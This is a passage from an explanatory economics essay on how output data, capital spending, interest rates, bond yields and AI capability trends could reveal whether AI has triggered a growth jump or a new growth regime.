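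The paper's equations suggest that the correction could be large. If firms already saw a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size during the build-out, they would want extra capital in advance, and the same total spending would imply a first boom that multiplied productivity by only about 1.9. The spending would even be consistent with no boom so far if firms saw a 50% yearly chance of one that multiplied productivity by 4.9, so spending data alone cannot show whether a boom has happened or firms only expect one.

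Wachter and Wachter also do not test the jump against a smooth alternative. Their calculation matches total spending by construction, so it can be tested only on the timing of that spending. The table compares the actual and projected figures with two simple cases without building delays. In the first, productivity jumps by 2.69 just before 2024. In the second, desired capital grows by 35% a year, the steady rate that gives the same total spending.

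| Capital spending, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and projected | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| One jump | 1,202 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| Steady growth | 371 | 500 | 674 | 908 |

Steady growth fits far better. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the timing problem and note that adding the usual costs of rapid expansion would not solve it, because investment after a single shock would still slow over time, while in the data it accelerates. They suggest that shortages of chips and electric power delayed the response. This is plausible, since a company that wants ten data centres at once may have to wait years for the power to run them. With long enough delays, however, a jump and a smooth rise can produce the same spending, so the data are compatible with a jump but don't favour it over a smooth rise.

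The 50% probability is a convention too. Wachter described it to The Capitol Forum as the best way to model "nobody knows", because a coin flip is the most uncertain yes-or-no event. But the result depends on how often one flips the coin. One flip a year gives a 75% chance of at least one boom in the two-year window. A single flip for the whole window would give 50%, and a flip every six months would give 94%. Laplace's rule has the same weakness when the length of a trial is arbitrary.

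Downey suggested that a 30% chance might be more realistic. That would lower the average GDP gain across the three scenarios from 26% to 16%, and a 10% chance would lower it to 8.5%. Readers can try other values in Wachter's spreadsheet, *AI transition calculator*. Wachter defends wide scenarios by pointing to the financial crisis. In 2007, she said, mainstream forecasters left out what happened in 2008 rather than giving it a low probability. This is a good argument for including large booms, but it doesn't support any particular probability for them.

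Wachter explained the two-year limit by saying that many industry forecasts run to the early 2030s, after which uncertainty returns to its normal level. The limit also keeps the AI sector's value finite, because at the paper's required return of 15%, a lasting probability p above about 8.9% would make expected growth exceed that return.

The scenarios also include no bad outcome. Even the lowest adds 5.4% to GDP, because it takes the first boom as given. If the belief behind the spending is wrong, Wachter and Wachter expect losses, possible bankruptcies and slower growth, and say the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They don't estimate how likely this is, so the 25%, 50% and 25% probabilities assume that the managers have been right so far.

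### When a jump makes households poorer

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much output a boom adds, but not who receives it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a jump that makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wanted to test whether AI could write a research paper. AI agents developed the model, the proofs and the main text from a short outline. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix, chose among drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that the result about when households would want to block AI development is incorrect as written, because the outline should have left out the risk of extinction. The results on share prices do not depend on that result.

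In the model, a "singularity" has a small chance of happening each year. When it happens, total consumption immediately rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. The rest goes to the owners of private AI capital, such as founders and early investors, whose stakes the household cannot buy. Consumption then grows at its old rate of 2% a year, so this is a level jump, like the booms in the other models.

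Publicly traded AI stocks offer partial insurance against a singularity. Their share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% when one occurs, so their dividends more than triple, while those of other stocks rise by only 20%. The household's consumption falls by a quarter at the same time, which makes an extra dollar worth 3.2 times as much (0.75^(−4)) with the risk aversion that Chen assumes. If a singularity has a 1% chance each year and no risk of extinction, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8.

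The effect on risk is the opposite in Wachter and Wachter's model, where booms raise consumption and share prices together. Shares then do best when investors need the money least, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. High prices for AI stocks could mean that investors expect a boom to make them rich, or that they fear it will make them poor. Estimating the probability of a jump from these prices therefore requires an assumption about who gains from it.

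Chen's mechanism offers another explanation for the capital spending. If investors accept lower returns on AI companies because the shares insure them, those companies can afford to build more even when productivity hasn't changed. In Wachter and Wachter's equations, a fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would by itself raise desired capital by 22%, but they argue that the required return has, if anything, gone up. Chen does not estimate the size of the effect, because the probabilities and income shares are illustrative.

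In the year of such a singularity, the national accounts would record explosive growth while the typical household's consumption fell by a quarter. Chen also considers a larger leap, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share drops to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid out to households, would instead raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

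## How output data could reveal a new growth regime

A single year of explosive growth could come from a new growth regime, a one-time jump in the level of output, or an extreme draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. The following years are much more informative, because growth stays high only in a new regime. A statistical test for a new regime therefore mainly tests whether high growth persists.

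### Searching for a break

Suppose an economist suspects that average growth changed in a particular year. The simplest test fits one average to the whole record, then separate averages before and after that year, and measures how much the split reduces the squared errors. At the usual 5% significance level, the test finds a change if the two averages differ by at least about two standard errors.

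The date of a break is usually unknown, so the economist repeats the test for every possible date and keeps the largest result. This search often turns up a date that looks special by chance, so the required difference rises to about 2.9 standard errors. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimise the squared errors, and further tests check whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would.

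These tests are poor at finding recent breaks. They need enough data on each side of a break to estimate an average, so a common rule is not to look for breaks in the first or last 15% of the record. The US quarterly data start in 1947, so a standard test today leaves out the last 12 years and could not place a break after 2014.

Small breaks are hard to find at any date. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2%, a one-point rise halfway through an 80-year record typically produces a difference of only 2.2 standard errors. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004), Edge, Laubach and Williams tested US labour productivity (output per hour of work) for a single break. Trend growth had fallen from about 3% a year to 1.5% in the 1970s and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. Yet the p-value for "no break" was about 10% for businesses outside farming, and about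 1% when farms were included. A test for one break is badly suited to a fall followed by a recovery, which is a good reason to use Bai and Perron's test for multiple breaks.

### Updating the odds each year

Hamilton's filter is more useful for following an economy as it changes, because it produces a new probability whenever a growth figure arrives. If a new regime would be permanent, the steps are:

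1. Take last year's probability, p, that the economy was already in the new regime.
2. Allow for a switch since then, which raises the probability to p + h(1 − p), where h is the hazard.
3. Convert this probability to odds and multiply them by f₂(x)/f₁(x), where x is the latest growth figure and f₁ and f₂ are its probability densities in the old and new regimes.

For example, suppose growth averages 2% in the old regime and 5% in the new one, with normally distributed shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a 0.5% chance of a switch each year. The economist is sure at first that the old regime still holds. A year of 6% growth is 6.5 times as likely in the new regime, so the probability of a switch rises from 0.5% to about 3%. If growth falls to 1% the next year, the probability drops back to 0.6%.

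Economists can also use later data to revise the probability for an earlier year. The revised probability is usually much closer to 0 or 1 than any estimate possible at the time.

The filter can assign probability only to regimes that the analyst has included. Fitting two regimes to postwar US data might give average growth rates of about 1.3% and 2.9%. If growth then ran at 20% for several years, the model would attribute those years to the 2.9% regime plus a series of extremely unlikely shocks. To look for a 20% regime, the analyst has to add it and its prior probability by hand, because the past data contain no example.

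### Jump tests and the frequency of GDP data

Financial economists have tests for jumps. A popular one, by Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Neil Shephard, compares two measures of how much a share price moves in a day. The first is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals, such as five minutes. The second is the sum of the products of neighbouring returns, ignoring their signs. A jump makes one return very large, and squaring it greatly increases the first sum. The second sum rises much less, because the large return is multiplied only by its small neighbours. After a standard rescaling, the two sums should be about equal unless the price jumped.

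The method works because ordinary movements shrink as the interval gets shorter, while a jump stays the same size. If output growth has a standard deviation of 2% over a year, its standard deviation over a day would be about 0.1%, and a 1% jump would stand out at nearly ten times that size. Over a quarter, the standard deviation is about 1%, so the same jump couldn't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

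The United States publishes GDP quarterly, and each figure covers the whole quarter. A jump in the middle of a quarter therefore raises that quarter's output by only half the jump, and the other half appears in the next quarter's growth. A 20% jump would still be obvious. But if firms took several years to adopt a new technology, the gain would not look like a jump even in daily data.

### How long detection takes

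Suppose growth has averaged 2%, with normal shocks of 2%, and an economist sees a 1-in-200 chance that it has just switched to a higher average, m. Each year's growth, x, changes the logarithm of the odds by

(m − 2) × (x − (m + 2)/2) / 2²

with every figure in percentage points. Growth above the midpoint between the two averages counts in favour of a switch, and growth below it counts against. If the switch has really happened, x averages m, and the log odds rise by (m − 2)²/8 in a typical year. They have to rise by 5.3 to get from 1 in 200 to even odds.

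| New average growth | Typical yearly change in the odds | Years to even odds | Years to odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | × 1.13 | 42 | 66 |
| 4% | × 1.6 | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | × 3.1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | × 3,000 | 1 | 1 |

A switch to 5% growth would therefore take about five years to detect, and a switch to 3% about 40. Luck can make the wait much longer. Ten years after a switch to 5%, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that the odds that a switch has happened are below even. If there is a 1-in-200 chance of a switch each year, the time needed to detect a switch to 3% falls to about 25 years, because the chance that a switch has already happened grows every year.

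Quarterly data don't shorten these waits. They provide four times as many growth figures, but each annualised figure is twice as noisy, so the estimated average is just as uncertain. Economists need data covering a longer period to make that estimate more precise, although tests for jumps do need more frequent data.

Normal shocks would make a single year of 20% growth overwhelming evidence, with odds of about two quadrillion to one for a regime that averages 20%. Heavy tails change this completely. If the shocks follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2%, their density is proportional to

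(1 + z²/3)^(−2)

where z is the distance from the average, measured in units of the scale. (This is a wider distribution than in the earlier Student-t examples, with a standard deviation of about 3.5%.) Growth of 20% lies nine units above the old average, so it is 28², or 784, times more likely in the new regime. Starting from 1 in 200, that gives odds of only about 4 to 1. A second year at 20% multiplies them by 784 again, to about 3,000 to 1.

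Those odds leave out level jumps, which could also explain the first fast year. Suppose there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year of a one-off jump that adds 18 points to that year's growth. The table gives the probability of each explanation.

| Explanation | Before the data | After one year at 20% | After a second year at 20% | If the second year is 2% instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New regime averaging 20% | 0.5% | 44% | 99% | 0.1% |
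| Level jump | 0.5% | 44% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Heavy-tailed shock | 99% | 11% | 0.2% | 20% |

One year of fast growth cannot show whether output has made a one-time jump or entered a new growth regime, so choosing between them depends on prior probabilities. For a large regime change, a second year of data nearly settles the question either way, provided that extreme years are independent. Two years are not enough if the cause of the first fast year can last for several years, as rebuilding after a war or a temporary surge of automation can.

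### Recognising the productivity boom of the 1990s

Real regime changes at the frontier have been much smaller than this, and economists have been slow to recognise them. US productivity growth picked up around 1996. Edge and colleagues collected the long-run forecasts that two government bodies and a survey of private forecasters published at the time. The table shows some of these forecasts, in percent a year.

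| Forecast from early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Forecasts barely moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000, about four years after the acceleration began. The slowdown of the 1970s took even longer to recognize. Productivity growth fell around 1973, but the Council of Economic Advisers did not lower its estimate of the trend to 1.5% until 1979.

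Forecasters in the 1990s had reason to be slow to recognize that productivity growth had picked up. In early 1997, official statistics showed that productivity had grown by only 0.7% in 1996. A year later the figure was 1.3%, and by early 1999 it was 2.5%. Edge and colleagues conclude that the data available at the time showed no acceleration until 1998.

They also found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts remarkably well:

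new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

This rule is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity hidden by noise. It is the best possible rule if the average drifts by small random amounts each year, as in the statistical forecasts that allow for slow change. After a lasting rise in growth, the estimate takes nearly six years to move halfway to the new rate. The rule would adjust far too slowly to a large jump. If growth switched from 2% to 20%, the estimate would be 4% after one year and only 10% after five, though economists would surely abandon the rule before then.

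A regime-switching model might have been quicker. Kahn and Rich built one at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), with a slow regime averaging 1.3% productivity growth and a fast one averaging 2.9%. They combined productivity with pay and consumer spending, each adjusted for inflation and divided by hours worked. Growth theory implies that all three follow the same long-run trend, so a shift in all of them is unlikely to be noise. They also included hours worked to remove the effect of the business cycle.

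The extra series matter a great deal because quarterly productivity growth is so noisy. Its standard deviation is nearly 4 percentage points, equivalent to about 2 points a year. With productivity data alone, it would typically take about nine years to move the odds from even to 20 to 1. Kahn and Rich reported in an earlier, more technical paper, *Tracking the new economy* (2003), that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of a regime change.

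To see how the full model would have performed at the time, Kahn and Rich ran it on the statistics available each August from 1993 onwards. The estimated probability of the fast regime rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. The model therefore detected the switch, which it dates to 1997, within two years and before most economists agreed that one had happened. This test somewhat overstates how well the model would have done, because Kahn and Rich designed it afterwards, knowing that growth had shifted between two rates.

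Adding share prices made the model worse, even though they can respond to news much faster than output does. The stock market was so volatile that the estimated regime probabilities fluctuated even when the estimates used later data.

In 2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth because pay was rising sluggishly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 the model's probability of the slow regime was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the earlier signal a "false alarm". But Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, found that productivity growth in the business sector was 1.9 percentage points a year lower from 2004 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004. By that dating, the slowdown had begun before the "false alarm", and the model's November 2006 estimate, made two years into the slowdown, was badly wrong.

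The fast growth of the 1990s lasted about nine years, and it was a real regime in a model where regimes can end. But computers turned out not to have permanently raised the growth rate, and no test could have shown that in 2000. A filter estimates which regime an economy is in now, but how long that regime will last has to be estimated separately, and that estimate is very uncertain when the record contains only one or two switches.

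### Revisions, long memory and straight lines

Data revisions remain large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth for the quarter at 1.5%, and the figure is now 2.2%. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised estimated productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Revisions of this size are too small to hide 20% growth, but they make it harder to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, which is not much larger than the revisions themselves.

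Long memory is harder to deal with because better statistics don't remove it. In a series with long memory, the effect of each shock fades so slowly that distant years remain correlated. In a typical example, the correlation between growth in neighbouring years is 0.43. For years a decade apart it is still 0.17, and for years 50 apart it is 0.09. In an ordinary model with the same correlation between neighbouring years, it would fall to 0.0002 after ten years.

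A decade of fast growth is weaker evidence of a new regime if growth has long memory. In this example, ten-year averages vary almost twice as much as they would if the years were independent. Long stretches of fast and slow growth then occur without any regime change, and tests for breaks often give false positives.

The opposite error is also common. Diebold and Inoue (2001) proved in *Long Memory and Regime Switching* that a series with occasional regime switches can look as if it has long memory, however much data there are. This happens when switches are rare, which is the case that matters for growth. The difference affects forecasts, since fast growth should gradually fade under long memory but continue in a new regime until something ends it. Statistical fit alone may not settle which explanation is right, so economists also need evidence about what caused the fast growth.

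A further difficulty is that a constant growth rate may be the wrong baseline. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount instead, following a straight line rather than an exponential curve. A Bayesian comparison by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) favoured the additive model even when they initially gave it low odds.

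If productivity follows a straight line, its percentage growth must fall. A rise of 1.5% a year from today's level would become 0.9% a year after 50 years, because the same yearly amount would be a smaller share of a larger total. A test that assumes constant percentage growth could mistake this slow decline for one or more switches to slower regimes. Conversely, a constant percentage rate would itself be an acceleration. (Output per person also depends on capital, education and how many people work, so its growth can stay steady for a long time while productivity growth declines.)

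Philippon's longest series nonetheless contain something like regime changes. The yearly increments were constant for long periods and rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two dates are not far from those that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found for England. There have been two more breaks in the 376 years since 1650, or about one every 190 years. That frequency makes the 1-in-200 prior in the detection example look reasonable for a switch of some kind, but not for a switch to 20% growth.

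Unlike the regime changes discussed so far, such a break raises the growth rate by an amount that fades over time. Suppose productivity starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 a year, and AI triples the increment to 0.03. Growth jumps from 1% to 3%. After 50 years productivity has reached 2.5, and the same increment adds only 1.2%. An economist who measured only growth rates could conclude that the boom had been temporary, even though the annual increment had permanently tripled.

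### Faster growth or a building boom?

US output is growing quickly. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts productivity growth outside farming at 4.9%, revised up from 3.6%. The productivity figure is the highest since the third quarter of 2020, during the rebound from the pandemic.

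A single quarter's growth rate reveals little about a new regime, however, because quarterly rates vary widely. GDP growth went from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Kahn and Rich found that productivity growth had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. Over the past year, productivity rose by 2.4%, and GDP by roughly 2%.

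These figures almost rule out that a 20% regime began a year ago. Even with the heavy-tailed shocks of the detection example, growth of about 2% over a year is about 750 times more likely in the old regime than in the new one. The figures are much less informative about smaller changes. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. With yearly shocks of 2%, an average over less than seven years has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the rise from 1.5% to 2.3% could easily be chance. The same figures fit Kahn and Rich's two regimes almost equally well, with odds of only 1.7 to 1 in favour of the fast one.

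Data centre construction complicates this further. GDP includes investment as soon as it takes place, so a new data centre adds to output before anyone uses it. This spending adds to growth only while it rises faster than the rest of the economy, so the extra growth would stop if spending levelled off as a share of GDP, even at a very high level.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the AI boom has added to US GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, it exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumes that the United States imports about three-quarters of the extra investment, and imports do not count towards GDP. In the model, the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages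 people to spend more, brings the total to 0.6%.

That averages less than 0.3 percentage points a year since mid-2024, and it raises the level of output. If the extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, where Furman expects it to be by the end of 2026, the buildout's effect grows to about 0.45% of GDP and then levels off. If the building and the AI stock gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Furman warns that this is only one model, and by design it excludes any productivity gains from using AI. He believes such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

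*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, reaches a similar view. It finds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. The staff think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they completed most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the opposite interpretation, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because the economy had reached the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when early spending starts to pay off.

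The third-quarter figures give this optimistic view some support, because output outside farming rose at a 4.9% rate while hours worked did not change. A pure building boom would normally require more hours. But firms can temporarily get more work from their existing staff when demand is strong, which is why Kahn and Rich adjusted for the business cycle. In the late 1990s, the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to such cyclical effects.

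A slowdown in data-centre construction would be the clearest test. If spending stopped rising and productivity growth stayed high, the building boom could no longer explain that growth. In 2001, productivity kept growing fairly quickly through a recession, which persuaded many economists that the acceleration was real. A similar test may be a long wait, since a projection described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts the cost of the buildout at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, well above the current share.

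Kahn and Rich's method could work less well for AI than it did for computers, because it assumes that pay eventually rises as fast as productivity. Weak pay therefore counts as evidence against a fast-growth regime. But if AI lets owners of capital keep most of the gains, as in Chen's model, pay could lag for years while productivity accelerated. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation, less than a third as much as productivity, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

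## Signs of a regime change outside GDP

GDP shows a change in growth only after it has happened, and noise can hide a moderate change for years. If AI is about to speed up growth, other figures should move earlier. Companies would build more machines, the owners of capital would collect a larger share of income, and interest rates would probably rise. AI systems would have to improve quickly before any of that happened.

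### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known tests of this kind are in William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, drafted in 2015 and published in 2021. Nordhaus asked whether improving computers would soon make growth accelerate sharply. The answer depends mostly on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers and software) and other inputs such as labour, is above 1. If σ is below 1, the other inputs become bottlenecks, as in the weak-links models.

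Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10% a year, and σ is 1.25. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, capital's share of income, θ, follows

θ/(1 − θ) = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital counts both how many machines there are and how good they are. The exponent is 0.2 here, so capital's share rises as machines improve. Output grows at θ times the growth of effective capital. If the stock of machines grows as fast as output, this simplifies to

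growth = 10% × θ/(1 − θ)

Together, the two equations imply that capital's share rises each year by 2% of its current value (10% × 0.2). The table starts from a share that gives 2% growth.

| Years from start | Capital's share of income | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2% |
| 27 | 29% | 4% |
| 55 | 50% | 10% |
| 75 | 75% | 30% |
| 90 | 100% | Unlimited |

Growth explodes even though the pace of innovation never changes. It takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 30%, so it accelerates gradually rather than jumping. Capital's share rises by 12 percentage points before growth reaches 4%, which gives plenty of warning. With σ at 0.8, capital's share would instead fall by 2.5% of its current level each year, and growth would fade.

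Nordhaus turned this reasoning into six tests, which a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises.

| Indicator | Why it should change | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up as fast-improving machines do more of the work | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | It approaches 100% as machines replace workers | Rising by about half a point a year |
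| Price of capital goods | It falls ever faster as computing becomes a larger part of them | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital relative to output | It rises because investment stays worthwhile without more workers | Falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises as firms buy more of what is getting cheaper | Rising, but over a century from dominating |
| Wage growth | It speeds up because each worker has more capital | Slowing |

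Four of the six indicators were moving the wrong way, and the other two too slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100.

Some of the series look different in 2026. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, though perhaps by chance, and the data-centre boom has sharply raised investment in computers. Workers' share of output outside farming is at a record low of about 53%.

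The evidence on substitution is still mostly negative. Computers' share of US business income remains below its dot-com peak despite far greater computing power. Wages also don't match Nordhaus's model, in which they grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or 80% as fast. Over the past year, real hourly pay rose less than a third as fast as productivity. Machines may be replacing workers more easily than the model assumes, but one year of pay data is weak evidence for that.

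None of these changes is close to what the model predicts shortly before an explosion. At half a percentage point a year, capital's share would take another 65 years to reach 80%. Its rise also began well before generative AI, and economists have other explanations for it, such as the growing market power of large firms.

Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting a gradual approach than at ruling out a sudden switch, because they extrapolate trends on the assumption that σ stays the same. An AI that could do most jobs would change σ, and we could not predict that change from years of data on spreadsheets and databases.

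### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates could react years before output does, because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) until the two balance.

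A standard formula for the real interest rate, r, combines these effects:

r = i + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)v + x

Here i measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, v is the variance of that growth, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. Risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With γ at 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution. If the standard deviation of growth rose from 2% to 10%, the rate would fall by about 2.9 points.

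Chow and colleagues tested the theory across countries and found that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, many of them using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

Lenders who were certain of 20% growth would demand very high interest, but those who only thought it possible would demand much less, so this test is weaker than it seems. Suppose γ is 2, and growth is 2% now but might switch permanently to 20% in ten years. The table shows how much that possibility adds to the yearly yield on a safe, inflation-proof bond that pays out in 30 years.

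| Chance of the switch | Rise in the 30-year real yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |
| 100% | 24 |

A one-in-ten chance of a new regime adds only about a third of a percentage point to long-term rates, which ordinary news about inflation or government debt could easily hide. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they consider it impossible.

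If extinction replaced the growth switch in this calculation, the first four figures would stay the same. A dead lender gets nothing from the bond, and one whose income has grown more than fifty-fold barely needs the money. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these extremes "doom" and "bliss" and show that both drive the value of a future dollar to zero. In their model, a bond price could show that investors expect an extreme outcome, but not whether they expect a good or bad one.

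### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved when AI companies released major models. In the first version of their paper, which covered 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

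The study followed bond yields from 30 trading days before each AI model release to 30 days after. In 2025 the releases came so close together that these windows overlapped, so the study used a regression to separate their effects. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

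Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they got a p-value of 0.04 for a window of 15 days on each side and 0.13 for 30 days. A different test, which allows one company's release to affect the timing of another's, gave 0.08 and 0.15. This evidence is moderate, and it is weaker for the longer window.

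They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer (p = 0.007 for the shorter window), but not around the 13 that pushed it back. The result had the same direction after they dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they tested 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately. The first version's sample ended in 2024, so most of the later releases are close to a fresh test.

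The fall in yields is surprising because yields should have risen if good news about AI had made investors expect a widely shared boom. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. Across 30 releases, those figures add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

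Both totals are hard to believe. If investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss fell by 2.93 percentage points, it must have started at least that high, which compounds to nearly 60% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi also have a more direct reason to doubt that a change in this chance is the whole explanation. An extreme outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But around AI releases, that ratio moved for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more.

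They discuss several other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little or lose their wages, which resembles Chen's model. Or the gains may go to wealthy households that save most of them and buy bonds. In both cases, yields can fall while investors expect total output to grow faster. Faster growth could also lower yields by making US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved, and yields on company bonds fell too. Firms that expect AI to be productive should want to borrow more, which would push yields up, so the other effects would have to outweigh this one for yields to fall.

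The bond evidence suggests that investors think AI matters to the whole economy, but it doesn't show that they expect a growth jump. Yields moved in the opposite direction from the simplest prediction, and every way of reconciling that move with an expected jump depends on who gains from the growth. Share prices are also inconclusive, because neither the S&P 500 nor the stock of the chipmaker Nvidia moved consistently around the releases.

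### Breaks and curves in AI progress

If machines are starting to speed up their own development, AI progress should accelerate before anything else does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

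The new doubling time of about 110 days is much shorter than earlier ones. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from 210 days to 110 raises the yearly growth in time horizons from 3.3-fold to 10-fold.

These four numbers look more like a curve than a single break, because a break in 2024 followed by steady growth would have left the doubling time constant afterwards. They can't settle the question, though, because METR has changed its set of tasks since then. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times change by less than 10% when the analysis allows for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and systematic errors in the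 human times could more than double or halve them. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

The choice of scale is also a problem, because time horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and a model that can work reliably for a week may need few extra skills to work for a month. Horizons could then shoot up without any acceleration in the underlying ability. A sharp break is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a curve is. Changing to another smooth scale can bend a straight line, but it can't create a sudden kink or change the ratio of the slopes just before and after one.

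Pretraining loss seems to have such a kink. It measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics.

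In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's current range for the speedup as 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even the low end is a large change, though 13 models are few for estimating both the date of the change and two slopes.

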